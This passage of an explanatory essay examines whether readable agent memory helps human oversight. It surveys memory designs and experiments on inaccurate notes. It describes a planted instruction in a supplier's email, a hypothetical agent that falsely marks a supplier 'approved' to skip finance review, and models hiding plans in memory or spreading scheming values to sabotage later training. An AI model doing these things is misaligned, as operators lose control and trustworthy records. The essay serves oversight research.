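# Inspectable agent memory as an audit surface for human oversight

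## What agents remember, and what reading it could reveal

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a code editor and choosing each step based on the previous one. Many agents now save some information from one session (a continuous run or conversation) to use in later ones. This agent memory may include a user's preferences, facts about a project, lessons from earlier mistakes and standing instructions.

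Most agent memory is ordinary text at present. *Route to Remember* (2026), which proposes an alternative, notes that today's agents keep a user's memory in text and must reread it on every turn. Because people can read text, an overseer (anyone responsible for checking an agent, such as its user, the organisation that runs it, its developer or an outside auditor) may be able to see what the agent will be working from before it acts, and correct it. Memory would then be an audit surface, a part of the system that people can examine for signs that something has gone wrong. Its usefulness depends on how the memory is created and what happens to it between the original event and the later decision.

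### Why a language model forgets

A language model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while people use it. In each call, the model takes in some text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that every call starts from scratch, and the model has only the contents of its context window to work from. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens of roughly four characters each.

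Even within a single chat, then, the continuity comes from outside the model. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless". If the second message depends on the first, the developer's program must resend the first or leave OpenAI's servers to do it. Even then, OpenAI bills all the earlier text as new input.

When a session ends, the program clears the context, and the model loses whatever it had worked out. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that this reset makes safety simpler, because an agent with a clean current prompt and authorised tool calls behaves well regardless of its past. Once an agent has memory, its past sessions matter too. A stored preference can determine the details of a tool call months later, and text that an attacker slipped into memory during one ordinary session can take effect in another,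 long after the attacker has left.

### The life of one entry

What people call an assistant's memory usually sits outside the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates it from the weights and from the current context: it consists of logs, profiles and documents, parts of which the product puts back into later prompts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, describe the traffic in and out of it as three operations. Write $\mathcal{M}_t$ for the store (the place that holds the agent's memory) at step $t$, and $\phi_t$ for whatever the agent has just produced or received. Then

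$$\mathcal{M}^{\text{form}}_{t+1} = F(\mathcal{M}_t, \phi_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_{t+1} = E(\mathcal{M}^{\text{form}}_{t+1}),$$

$$m_t = R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, \mathcal{Q}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q}).$$

Formation, $F$, picks out material that may be useful later. Evolution, $E$, merges it with existing memories, settles conflicts and discards material. Retrieval, $R$, takes the current observation $o_t$ and the task $\mathcal{Q}$ and returns a selection $m_t$, and the agent's policy $\pi$ uses that selection to choose the action $a_t$. For oversight, it matters that a person who opens the store reads $\mathcal{M}$, while the model acts on $m_t$.

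Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that buys parts. On Monday, a human buyer writes to it that a supplier, Delmar Fittings, looks fine, but finance still has to sign off. The session then ends. The agent uses a managed memory service that works as described in Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*. A model reads the conversation and extracts items that make sense on their own. It classifies each item as a fact, an event, an instruction or a task, and gives it a topic key. A new fact supersedes an older one with the same key, but the old version stays in the history. The service then stores each item as an entry with a text index. Every entry except a task also gets a vector, a list of numbers that lets software find entries similar in meaning to a query.

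On Thursday somebody asks the purchasing agent for 400 brackets. The service analyses the query, searches several indexes at once, ranks the results, and has a model write an answer from the best of them. The answer, "Delmar Fittings is an approved supplier," enters the agent's context, and the agent places the order.

A model has rewritten the buyer's remark twice, once at extraction and once at recall. For an audit, it matters a good deal whether the evidence is a raw record, meaning a full trace of what the agent saw and did, or a condensed note that a model wrote from such records. Cloudflare's service keeps the original messages word for word beside the extracted entries, so a reader who doubted an entry could go back to Monday's messages and find the missing condition. Other systems add more rewriting. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents an experimental feature for agents built on the company's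 Claude models, in which a model rereads a store together with 1 to 100 past session transcripts and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. The feature leaves the old store unchanged, so developers can compare the two and discard the new one.

### The forms memory takes

The simplest form of agent memory is a text file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context and loads instructions that the user wrote, along with notes that Claude wrote for itself about the user's role and corrections, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index file, whichever comes first, load at the start, and Claude opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. All these files are on the user's own machine, where the user can read, edit or delete them.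 Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a similar store of text documents for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. The developer has access to the store, and every change creates a new version, so the developer can check who changed what and when.

Some agent memories are database entries with vectors attached, as in Cloudflare's service. Anyone with access to the database can read an entry's text, but people can't interpret the vector by looking at it, even though it helps determine whether the entry is ever retrieved.

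A third form stores activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. Software routinely saves some of these in a key-value cache so that the model need not process the same text twice. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, notes that such caches usually last no longer than a session. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes saving every session's cache together with the raw text, restoring the cache when a question arrives, and rereading the text if the cache has expired or a new model can't use it. The accuracy of this design has not been measured. Nobody can read the cache directly, so an overseer would depend on the saved text.

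Agents can also store memory in model weights. *RPMem* (2026), again a research system, compresses each session into a fixed-size block of numbers, blends it with the blocks from earlier sessions, and turns the result into a small set of add-on weights for an otherwise frozen model. People cannot read those weights as statements, so an overseer can only question the model. Questioning has problems too. When *Route to Remember* trained facts about users into weights, the model lost older facts and failed to detect when a fact had never been recorded. The proposed remedy was to check the model's answers against a text store.

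Hu and colleagues call memory made of discrete, external units typically transparent and easy to edit. That is true of the format, but the format doesn't determine who has access. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, separates visible memory, which users can access, from internal memory, which may stay hidden from them even though it consists of stored facts. Readable memory here means memory that a person can in practice read, and usually edit, in ordinary language. Opaque memory persists and affects behaviour, but a person cannot read it because of its format or because somebody withholds access.

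### Three faults an overseer might find

Saying that an agent believes a statement is shorthand for saying that it will act as though the statement were true. In the example so far, the purchasing agent mistakenly believes that Delmar is approved because the model that wrote the note accidentally dropped a condition. Such errors are well documented. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for proposals that the user had never acknowledged. Of those that reached the store, 86 to 100 per cent were recorded as confirmed information.

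Suppose the same entry had a different history. The buyer never mentioned Delmar. The agent read a quotation that Delmar had emailed, found a line in the small print telling purchasing systems to record the firm as an approved supplier, and did so. This is a planted entry, one that an outsider caused the agent to store in order to steer it later. The trick would not fool a human buyer. Qingyao Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, observes that a person who reads "ignore your previous instructions" on a web page does not take it as an order, whereas an application built on a language model may obey.

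In a third version, finance has turned Delmar down, and the refusal is in the agent's context. The agent writes "approved" anyway, because suppliers with that label skip a check that slows orders down, and it now works towards getting orders through. That is a misaligned goal, meaning one the agent pursues although its user and operator did not request it and would not endorse it.

The stored line is identical in all three cases. A reader with the finance department's list can see that it is wrong, but can't tell from the line alone how the error arose, and the remedy depends on that. In the first case, correcting the entry is enough. In the second, the overseer also needs to find whatever else the agent stored from that email. In the third, the correction may not last, because the disposition that produced the entry is in the weights or in another note, and the agent can write the same line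 again.

To tell the cases apart, an overseer has to trace the entry to its origin. Some products make this possible. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows developers which agent and session a memory came from. In the example, such a log would lead to Monday's session, and the transcript would contain either the buyer's remark, the small print or the refusal.

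### Five conditions

An agent's memory will reveal faults like these only if five conditions hold: the store contains everything that persists (completeness), its entries match what happened (accuracy), a reader can tell a bad entry from a good one (recognition), the agent's behaviour depends on what the entries say (influence), and somebody looks (attention). The experiments, product data and incident reports that follow test each condition.

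Completeness fails most obviously when some of the memory is opaque. It can also fail in systems that keep only text, because much of what carries over between sessions is not memory in the usual sense. Ding and colleagues include permissions, login credentials, lists of open commitments and part-completed purchases in what carries over. If the purchasing agent set up a standing order with Delmar on Monday, the order will renew whatever the notes contain. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, notes that users who can see a store at all see its contents at only one moment, and cannot tell what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. A note that shaped Thursday's order could be gone by Saturday. Anthropic's versioned stores reduce this problem by keeping the versions of deleted memories too, though by default only for 30 days.

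Notes need to be accurate about what the agent saw, what it did, and where a claim came from. They can still be useful when they are wrong about the world, since false entries are what an overseer hopes to catch. "Delmar is approved" is false, but it is still a faithful guide to what the agent will do. If the entry had read "approved, confirmed with finance on Monday" when no such exchange took place, a reviewer (a person who reads entries and judges them) would have had good reason to let it through. Comparing the entry with the raw record would expose the invention, provided the record still exists. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but exempts its memory files, so a note can outlast the evidence for it.

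Even when the store is complete and accurate, a reader may miss a bad entry. "Delmar Fittings: approved" looks like the true entries around it, and one of Anthropic's hosted stores can hold 10,000 memories. A note advising the agent to split large orders so that they never reach finance would be easier to notice, because its purpose is obvious. An AI auditor, a model that reads and judges entries, could handle the volume, but the audit would then depend on how good the model's judgement is.

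The condition people most readily take for granted is that a memory entry influences what the agent does. Anthropic states that Claude treats its memory files as context and that nothing enforces them. An entry may also never reach the model. *MemAudit* (2026) gives simulated users a hidden profile, then tries to reconstruct the profile from what the agent kept. It reads the memory store both in full and through the agent's own retrieval, because a system can fail to record something, or record it and then fail to retrieve it. If an entry has no effect, an alarm about it is false and editing it fixes nothing, though the entry may still be a useful symptom of a problem elsewhere.

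The direct test of a memory's influence is replay, which means rerunning the task with the memory changed or removed and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for people who work with coding agents, uses a method that takes less compute. After each run, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the exchange and labels each memory in the prompt as violated, as having shaped the result, as not applicable or as having no visible effect. These labels are a model's reading of one transcript, so they cannot show what the agent would have done without the memory.

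Attention depends on people, and software can only make it easier. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that lets an agent use memory but reserves inspecting and consolidating it for tools outside the agent's reach, where people can see what happens. The design also logs which memories the agent consulted and whether it followed them, but somebody still has to open the log. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found more effort going into accumulating and retrieving stored state than into governing it. In the purchasing example, the bad entry sits in the store from Monday to Thursday. If nobody opens it in those three days, the other four conditions can all hold and the order will still go out.

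## Arguments that readable memory makes agents safer to oversee

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make the most ambitious case for readable memory in a philosophy paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They argue that people are much less likely to lose control of a very capable AI system if it keeps its goals and beliefs in files of ordinary sentences. People could then write the goals in plain English, read what the agent believes, and disable it if its plans look dangerous. Later writers on agent memory have been more worried, mainly because memory lets an agent's behaviour change after its developers have tested it.

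### The argument step by step

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a program of this kind a language agent. It calls a language model repeatedly, and between calls it keeps one or more files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory covering their job, relationships and goals, and the program records what they observe as sentences in a "memory stream". The model scores these memories for importance and sometimes draws general conclusions from them, which also go into the stream. Each day the program gives the model the important memories, the model writes a plan, and the resident follows it unless events lead the model to revise it. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day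 asking people for their votes.

Their argument that such agents are easier to oversee has four steps:

1. A language agent keeps its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in ordinary language.
2. The program around the model gives those sentences their roles. A sentence works as a belief because the program hands it to the model as one when it asks for a plan, and the agent then carries out the plan.
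3. The agent therefore behaves much as a person with those beliefs and desires would, and people can predict it in the way they predict each other.
4. So people can find out what the agent is after by reading its files, and can change its aims by writing in them.

The conclusion holds only if the files contain everything that bears on the agent's goals and the sentences in them control what the agent does. These are demanding forms of the completeness and influence conditions. The argument does not require the agent to have real beliefs or desires.

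### Three problems that written goals might ease

Developers usually train an AI system by choosing a mathematical function to represent the goal and using a learning algorithm to adjust the system's weights until it does well on that function. Reward misspecification occurs when the function fails to capture what the developers want. In 2017, Popov and colleagues tried to teach an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language agent wouldn't need such a function. The developer would write the instruction in English, and the model would not interpret flipping a brick as stacking it.

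This moves part of the problem to the training of the model that interprets the sentence. Some of that training rewards answers that people approve of, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves list as a source of misspecified rewards. One agent trained to grasp a ball learned to fool its human assessors by hovering its arm between the camera and the ball, and language models learned to give different answers depending on what users seemed to think. A written goal spares the developer from designing a reward for each new task, but the model may still interpret the goal in whatever way its training rewarded.

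Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. During training the system learns to pursue something that correlates with the intended goal, and the difference appears only in new situations. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved the agents to an environment with many keys and few chests, the agents pursued keys as well as open chests, because the reward had reinforced the means along with the end. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to pursue the gem, since its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. A developer can tell a language agent which one matters, or that keys are useful only for opening chests.

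Written goals also make this kind of error easier to see. If the purchasing agent's notes listed "avoid finance review" as a standing goal rather than a step in one urgent order, a reviewer could tell that a means had turned into an end. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that a language agent could misjudge an unfamiliar situation. They imagine one in charge of a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with its operators, that meets an unknown intelligent life form and might carry on mining even though the mining harms it. They reply that a human might do the same, and that the agent would still write down its reasons in ordinary language. But because the vessel is out of contact, nobody could read those reasons until the damage was done.

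A system is uninterpretable when people can't work out, in terms they understand, why it does what it does. A neural network has a vast number of parameters that don't correspond one by one to things in the world, and a single neuron may store information about both dogs and cars. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a language agent's beliefs, desires and plans, which people can read, from the computation inside the model that produces a plan, which people can't. They think humans are much the same, since people explain each other's actions by reasons without reading anyone's neurons. They don't claim that language agents solve the problem of uninterpretability.

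To illustrate how much all this might matter, they start from estimates that Carlsmith published in 2021. Given artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent able to pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals, Carlsmith put the probability at 0.4 that systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than similar systems without that safeguard. If so, there is a 0.65 chance that some systems will meet inputs that set off power-seeking, a 0.4 chance that the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity, and a 0.95 chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide both of the 0.4 estimates by ten and halve the 0.65:

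$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

The bolder calculation puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.05 per cent. Gentler reductions of a half, a quarter and a half put it at 1.9 per cent. Of these reductions, the one in the chance that power-seeking grows out of control depends most on an audit surface. The paper argues that because the agent stores its plans in ordinary language, people could detect and disable an agent that was planning to seek power, and AI systems less capable than the agent could do the checking. In the bolder calculation, this reduction makes catastrophe ten times less likely. The figures illustrate the argument, and the size of each reduction is a judgement, so they are not evidence that reading an agent's files works.

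### Whether a sentence means what it appears to mean

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that an agent's architecture enforces the roles of its stored beliefs and desires. In online discussion of the paper, a critic called this claim extremely strong and offered a counterexample using BabyAGI, an early language agent that keeps a queue of tasks. If someone wrapped the queue in a function that stored the opposite of each task and reversed it when the agent retrieved the task, the file could contain an instruction not to write a poem, and the agent would write the poem. The critic's point was that English words in a file need not have their ordinary meaning.

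The reply was that the argument never required the words to keep their ordinary meaning. Let $\tau_A(s)$ be the belief or instruction on which agent $A$ acts when the program supplies a stored sentence $s$. In the critic's example, $\tau_A(s) = \neg s$, whereas a naive reader assumes $\tau_A(s) = s$. An overseer who can work out $\tau_A$ can still interpret the agent, and each agent's architecture determines its $\tau_A$. Someone who reads the modified BabyAGI code will find the reversal and can then translate every task in the queue.

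This answers the example, because the reversal is in code that a person can read. But much of a language agent's architecture is the model, whose contribution to $\tau_A$ is in the weights. Suppose training has disposed the purchasing agent's model to treat "approved" as permission to skip every check, including those on price and quantity. No line of code contains that rule, and an overseer could discover it only by watching what the agent does with the word. A member of the public using a commercial assistant usually can't read the code either. The philosophers accepted in the same exchange that their claims about safety would need empirical verification, and replay is the obvious way to get it.

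### What a model would need in order to exploit its agent

The model may also have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine that a future model, GPT-10, has unexpectedly developed its own aims and, when used to run an agent, writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those aims. They give two reasons to worry less about this. First, nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. Second, its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by saving information in the agent's memory, where people could see it.

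Another critic objected that developers already train models by judging their behaviour over fairly long tasks, which in effect teaches a model that it is part of an agent. The response was that having goals is different from being able to use an agent to pursue them. Among the huge number of prompts that a model answers, a few come from agents. To exploit one of those agents, the model would have to:

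- work out that the prompt comes from an agent that can act in the world
- devise a plan for steering the agent towards its own goals
- save the plan where it can find it again after losing its context, without outside observers detecting it.

The critic expected models to meet all three requirements, arguing that the prompt or the training would reveal to the model that it was running an agent, that an agent with almost any goal has some reason to seek influence, and that external memory gives it somewhere to keep the plan. The reply was that a model trained to act as an agent and then left to run on its own is a different design from a language agent, and that the dangers of other designs don't count against language agents.

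Later developments support the critic's view of the model's awareness of its situation. Claude Code has Claude write notes for its own later use, so the model doesn't have to infer from a stray prompt that an agent is running. Developers now train models for agent work, and a definition of agents that excluded those models would leave out many of the agents people use. The safety claim therefore rests mostly on the difficulty of hiding a plan. A model that must plan across sessions has to leave some trace, which an overseer can look for in readable memory but not in an opaque store.

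The safety benefit of readable memory also disappears if the model doesn't need to store a plan. Every session starts from the same weights, so if those weights incline the model to skip finance checks, it will skip them from one session to the next without needing a note, and the overseer will find nothing in the files to object to. How easily training can put such goals into weights is an empirical question that this exchange couldn't settle.

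Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that developers could add protection by leaving the reasoning model as it is and improving the agent's memory and tools instead. They also suggest that a model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for danger before the agent acts. Alternatively, the program could consult ten copies of the model and let the agent act only if all ten recommended the same plan. Because the copies share the same weights, requiring agreement would catch random errors but miss a tendency they all have. A separate grader is a better check, although it can judge only what the plan contains.

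Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer hinted at in the prompt and never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the models inside language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that they had failed to reproduce the result with GPT-4. The claim about prompts fits poorly with an agent that has long-term memory, because its prompt includes whatever the memory store returns. A stored line saying that the buyer likes Delmar is that sort of hint.

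A separate worry is that anyone who gets access to a plain-English goal can change it. Yum argued in 2024 that aligning AI systems could make people less safe on balance, because malicious actors could use the aligned systems to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shared many of Yum's concerns, but that the claim about language agents was that they reduce the chance of humans losing control, which is a different danger. The two dangers overlap in agent memory, because an outsider who plants an entry is misusing the agent, and the agent's owner has lost some control over it.

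### How a new belief can change an old goal

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a goal in natural language has a clear interpretation in many different situations. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives a reason to doubt that the interpretation will stay the same as the agent learns. Most of what an agent learns, such as which folder reports belong in, only helps it do its job, but some beliefs change what its goals apply to. A child who discovers that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Herd's example for AI is an agent whose core values are to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. After thinking about the concept of people, it stores the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. The wording of its values has not changed, but the agent now applies them very differently.

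Suppose a purchasing agent has a standing instruction to buy only from approved suppliers, and it later records that a supplier with two trouble-free deliveries counts as approved. Each entry looks reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent buy from suppliers that finance hasn't approved. A reviewer who checked only the agent's goals would find nothing wrong. Readable memory helps because the reviewer can also see the new belief, but they have to consider entries in combination, and a store of 10,000 entries contains nearly 50 million pairs.

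Herd thinks developers would ideally prevent an agent from learning beliefs like this, but doubts they can neatly separate such learning from the kind that makes the agent useful. The essay offers little data. It mentions reports of chats, mostly with ChatGPT, in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but Herd acknowledges not having studied the reports closely. When the essay appeared in April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning in the way the argument supposes. Agents now write and reorganise notes for themselves, which makes the argument more pressing and Herd's proposed test easier to run. In this test, researchers would give an agent a memory system, put it in a text-based simulated environment, let it form new beliefs and measure what happens to its values.

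### Misalignment that appears after the tests

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in May 2025, discusses what Herd's worry means for audits. It describes how a model could pass the tests that developers usually run before release, then become dangerous through its long-term memory. The danger is scheming, in which an AI covertly works towards goals that its developers don't share. A model might scheme only rarely at first, but memory could make scheming common.

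In its example, an AI dislikes part of how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, perhaps swapping meaningless filler text for something more pleasant. Occasionally, though, it writes a prominent note in a memory bank that people can't read, to make later instances care more about the issue. Those instances read the note and add to it. Over a long deployment, this could grow into a motive strong enough for the AI to act against the developer, for instance by secretly corrupting the data for its next model.

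Redwood Research thinks a selection effect makes it more plausible that values an overseer would worry about will spread through memory. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, unlike one that only wants to finish today's task. So the values most likely to spread include the most worrying ones.

Even careful testing before release might miss all this. The failure may need a long series of small changes, spread over a deployment much larger than the testing budget. Testers can build an artificial memory bank of realistic size, but its entries won't have survived months of earlier instances choosing what to keep, use or discard. Reading the memory only once, at the start, is therefore close to useless for an overseer, because the memory is empty or artificial then and the entries that matter come later.

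The countermeasures on Redwood Research's list all have drawbacks. Developers can repeat their audits during deployment, but the audit team may be busy with the next model. They can ask the AI whether its memory shows signs of a spreading value, but this works only until the AI comes to share the value and prefers not to report it. They can split the memory into independent stores, or periodically delete it and return the AI to its original state, which loses anything useful it had learned. They can also have a copy of the AI without the memory check the original's actions, but the copy may misjudge them because it lacks context. Redwood Research also recommends keeping memory in a legible form that is easier to audit, such as text, but doubts that text will stay competitive or be sufficient.

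Redwood Research called the risk speculative. In May 2025 it knew of no clear examples, and it could not say whether the values would spread through stored vectors, shared documents or continued training. The scenario is still a useful reason to keep reading memory after release. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't provide this reason, because the goals of the agents they describe come mainly from whoever sets up the agents.

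### Proposals for designers, regulators and buyers

If developers are going to give agents memory anyway, they can at least choose a form that helps overseers. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes four principles for episodic memory, meaning an agent's memory of particular events in which it took part:

1. Users should be able to interpret the memories.
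2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The format should let users isolate memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. AI agents should not be able to edit the memories.

DeChant allows for memories in formats other than text. Raw video, images or language would be directly interpretable, but complete records may be too large to search, so the agent may keep compressed representations instead. These could satisfy the first principle indirectly if the system can accurately summarize them and answer questions such as whether the agent has ever done a certain thing. The overseer would then depend on the summaries, and could not tell from a summary alone whether a missing event was left out or never happened to the agent.

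Memories can be deleted reliably when they are stored as separate entries. A single human memory draws on many brain regions at once, and an agent memory designed this way would be very hard to edit. DeChant compares editing it to removing information from a model's weights, which researchers have found unreliable. Separate entries also let an overseer who manages the memory decide what the agent knows about its past. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but few sources contain its own history.

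DeChant's ban on editing is meant to protect the record. An agent whose reward depends on what it reports from memory could get more reward by changing the memory than by changing its behaviour. Current products don't follow this principle well. Claude Code writes its own notes, and Anthropic's Dreams feature has a model rewrite a whole memory store. But Dreams keeps the old store, and a protected copy may serve DeChant's purpose nearly as well as a ban.

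DeChant argues that memory also creates safety risks, even when it meets these principles. To keep up a complicated deception, an agent has to remember what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, pressured to act illegally in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. An agent that remembers past safety audits might also learn their timing and evade them. An agent with something to conceal can therefore use the same records that help overseers reconstruct events.

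In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regulating the user interfaces of AI agents. They examined 22 agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Agent, and identified six interface patterns that regulators could require. One is memory that users can inspect and edit, which would let them remove private information and correct the agent's wrong inferences about them. The rules could also stop developers from hiding these controls deep in a settings menu, and safety institutes or independent evaluators could check that the controls work.

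Developers have some reason to offer such controls because people find them useful. Feng and colleagues still favour regulation, so that nobody quietly removes the controls for convenience or after a market test. They also advise regulators to begin with the features that developers have the least incentive to provide, so editable memory may not be an early priority. A rule about the interface would cover only what the interface displays, not the hidden internal memory at issue in the *FORGETMENOT* audit.

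Feng and colleagues name no law that requires an agent's memory to be readable. They present such a requirement as one regulators could adopt, and their legal precedents concern other interfaces: unsubscribe buttons in marketing emails, accessibility rules, and the consent and opt-out controls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Privacy rights might cover some of what an assistant stores about its user, but they are a poor fit for the purchasing agent, whose most important entry is about a supplier.

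Organisations that choose a memory system could also ask for better documentation. Mozilla's *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* announces a draft Agent Memory System Card, developed with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. Providers fill in the card, which is similar to those that describe models and datasets. An overview at the top covers performance, whether information is kept from unauthorised people and applications, where data is physically stored, and how users can control what the system remembers and inspect, edit, export and permanently delete their memories. The card is meant for auditors, regulators and corporate buyers as well as users. Mozilla decided against ratings or a combined score, so readers have to weigh the evidence themselves.

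Such a card would make it easier to find out, before buying a product, whether its memory store can be inspected. Mozilla wants providers to present evidence on performance and unauthorised access, but the overview asks them only to explain how users can edit memory. None of its six headings covers whether the entries match what happened, or whether the agent's behaviour changes after a user corrects one. A provider could truthfully complete the whole overview for an agent that ignores corrections to its notes. Mozilla published the template as a draft and opened it to comments for three weeks, so those questions could still be added.

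## Experiments on whether stored notes match what happened

Readable memory helps an overseer only if the notes accurately record the sessions they describe. Between June and October 2026, five research groups tested this, mostly by having models write notes about conversations or tasks whose content the researchers already knew. They found many errors, all of which arose without an outsider planting content.

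### Where a note loses its meaning

A model that condenses a session has to reword each item it keeps so that the item makes sense alone. But a line in a conversation gets part of its meaning from the lines around it. An assistant's suggestion means one thing if the user answers "yes, always do that" and another if the user changes the subject. A stand-alone note has to convey that context itself, and "the user prefers X" is shorter than an account of who suggested X and what happened next. The program may later have a model merge and shorten the notes again, sometimes without going back to the transcript.

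Suppose the human buyer writes to the purchasing agent: "Maybe we try Delmar for the March brackets, if finance clears them. I quite like their packaging." Three rewrites could take the note through these versions:

| Version | Text in the store | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First note | Buyer may try Delmar for the March brackets if finance clears them; quite likes their packaging. | Nothing important |
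| Rewrite 1 | Buyer plans to use Delmar for brackets once finance clears them; likes their packaging. | "Maybe" became a plan, and March disappeared |
| Rewrite 2 | Buyer uses Delmar for brackets and likes them. | The plan became a practice, the condition disappeared, and the liking moved from the packaging to the firm |
| Rewrite 3 | Delmar is the buyer's preferred bracket supplier. | A liking became a ranking of suppliers |

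Each version is a plausible shortening of the one above it, so a reviewer who compared only neighbouring versions might approve them all. The damage is obvious only in comparison with the buyer's original message.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed model-written notes through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. When Gemma-4-31B wrote the notes, 8.4 per cent changed the timing of an event at the first extraction, and 69.7 per cent did by the fourth round. The share that changed an event's status, for instance from planned to done, rose from 15.8 to 78.1 per cent. With a Qwen model, both rates passed 90 per cent. Notes in later rounds also differed in other ways, such as how many passages they cited, so Liu and Zhao don't claim that rewriting caused the whole rise. They measured timing and status but not the strength of preferences, so the last row of the table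 is an illustration.

### Suggestions the user never accepted

A single round of note-writing can also turn an assistant's suggestion into a user's instruction. The audit in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* tests for this with 160 scenarios, each in five versions. In one scenario, the user mentions an invitation, and the assistant offers to accept all future invitations whenever the calendar is free. The user agrees in one version, and in another ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. In the other three, the user accepts only for friends from a painting class, accepts and later changes the rule, or never receives the offer. The audit spreads the scenarios over 50 simulated histories of 18 sessions each.

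The two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, then processed the histories with their own memory systems, running on either Qwen3.8-Flash or DeepSeek-Flash. Hermes reviews each finished session and updates text files about the user, general matters and its own skills. OpenJarvis extracts facts after every conversation turn. An AI auditor then read the stores and checked what had happened to each suggestion.

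| Agent and model | Accepted suggestions stored | Ignored suggestions stored | Stored ignored suggestions recorded as confirmed | Stored limited acceptances that kept the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% | 73% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% | 59% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% | 11% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% | 4% |

Between about 19 per cent (Hermes on DeepSeek) and 63 per cent (Hermes on Qwen) of all ignored suggestions, including those that were never stored, ended up as apparent facts. OpenJarvis stored accepted and ignored suggestions at almost the same rate and labelled nearly all the ignored ones as confirmed, so an entry in its store is almost no evidence that the user agreed. Its format has no explicit place to record acceptance or limits. Hermes kept limits more often, but in 27 to 47 per cent of cases it still held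 the old rule after the user had changed it.

False notes can also come with false evidence. In a related test of LangMem, a software library for agent memory, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks narrated by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem recorded that the user preferred author-narrated audiobooks and gave as an example a memoir they had chosen, though they had chosen nothing. The specific example would probably make the entry more convincing to a reviewer than a bare preference.

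Models drafted these histories, and a model judged the stores. Human annotators checked a model's memory audits on 50 samples and agreed with it about acceptance 88 per cent of the time. Real conversations are also less clear-cut than the scenarios. The researchers found 395 suggestions by assistants in a sample of real chat logs from WildChat. Users explicitly accepted 7 per cent of them, ignored 24 per cent, and simply carried on with the proposed activity in 41 per cent of cases. If an assistant offers to register someone for in-person sessions and they reply "email me the schedule", they have probably agreed to this registration, but perhaps not to all future ones. When the researchers tested this kind of reply in 40 scenarios, LangMem turned 79 per cent of the stored suggestions into general preferences, compared with 84 per cent after explicit acceptance and 77 per cent after no response.

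### Checking a note against its sources

An obvious safeguard is to make the model cite the passages on which it based each note. DerivAudit, the method that Liu and Zhao developed, tests how much those citations are worth. It has four steps:

1. A note is divided into everything that must be true for the whole note to hold. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires a move, a job and a causal link between them.
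2. Models judge each requirement using only the passages that the note cites.
3. A keyword search adds up to 12 passages from before the note was written, with a limit of 16 in total. The passages appear in date order, with no sign of which ones the note cited.
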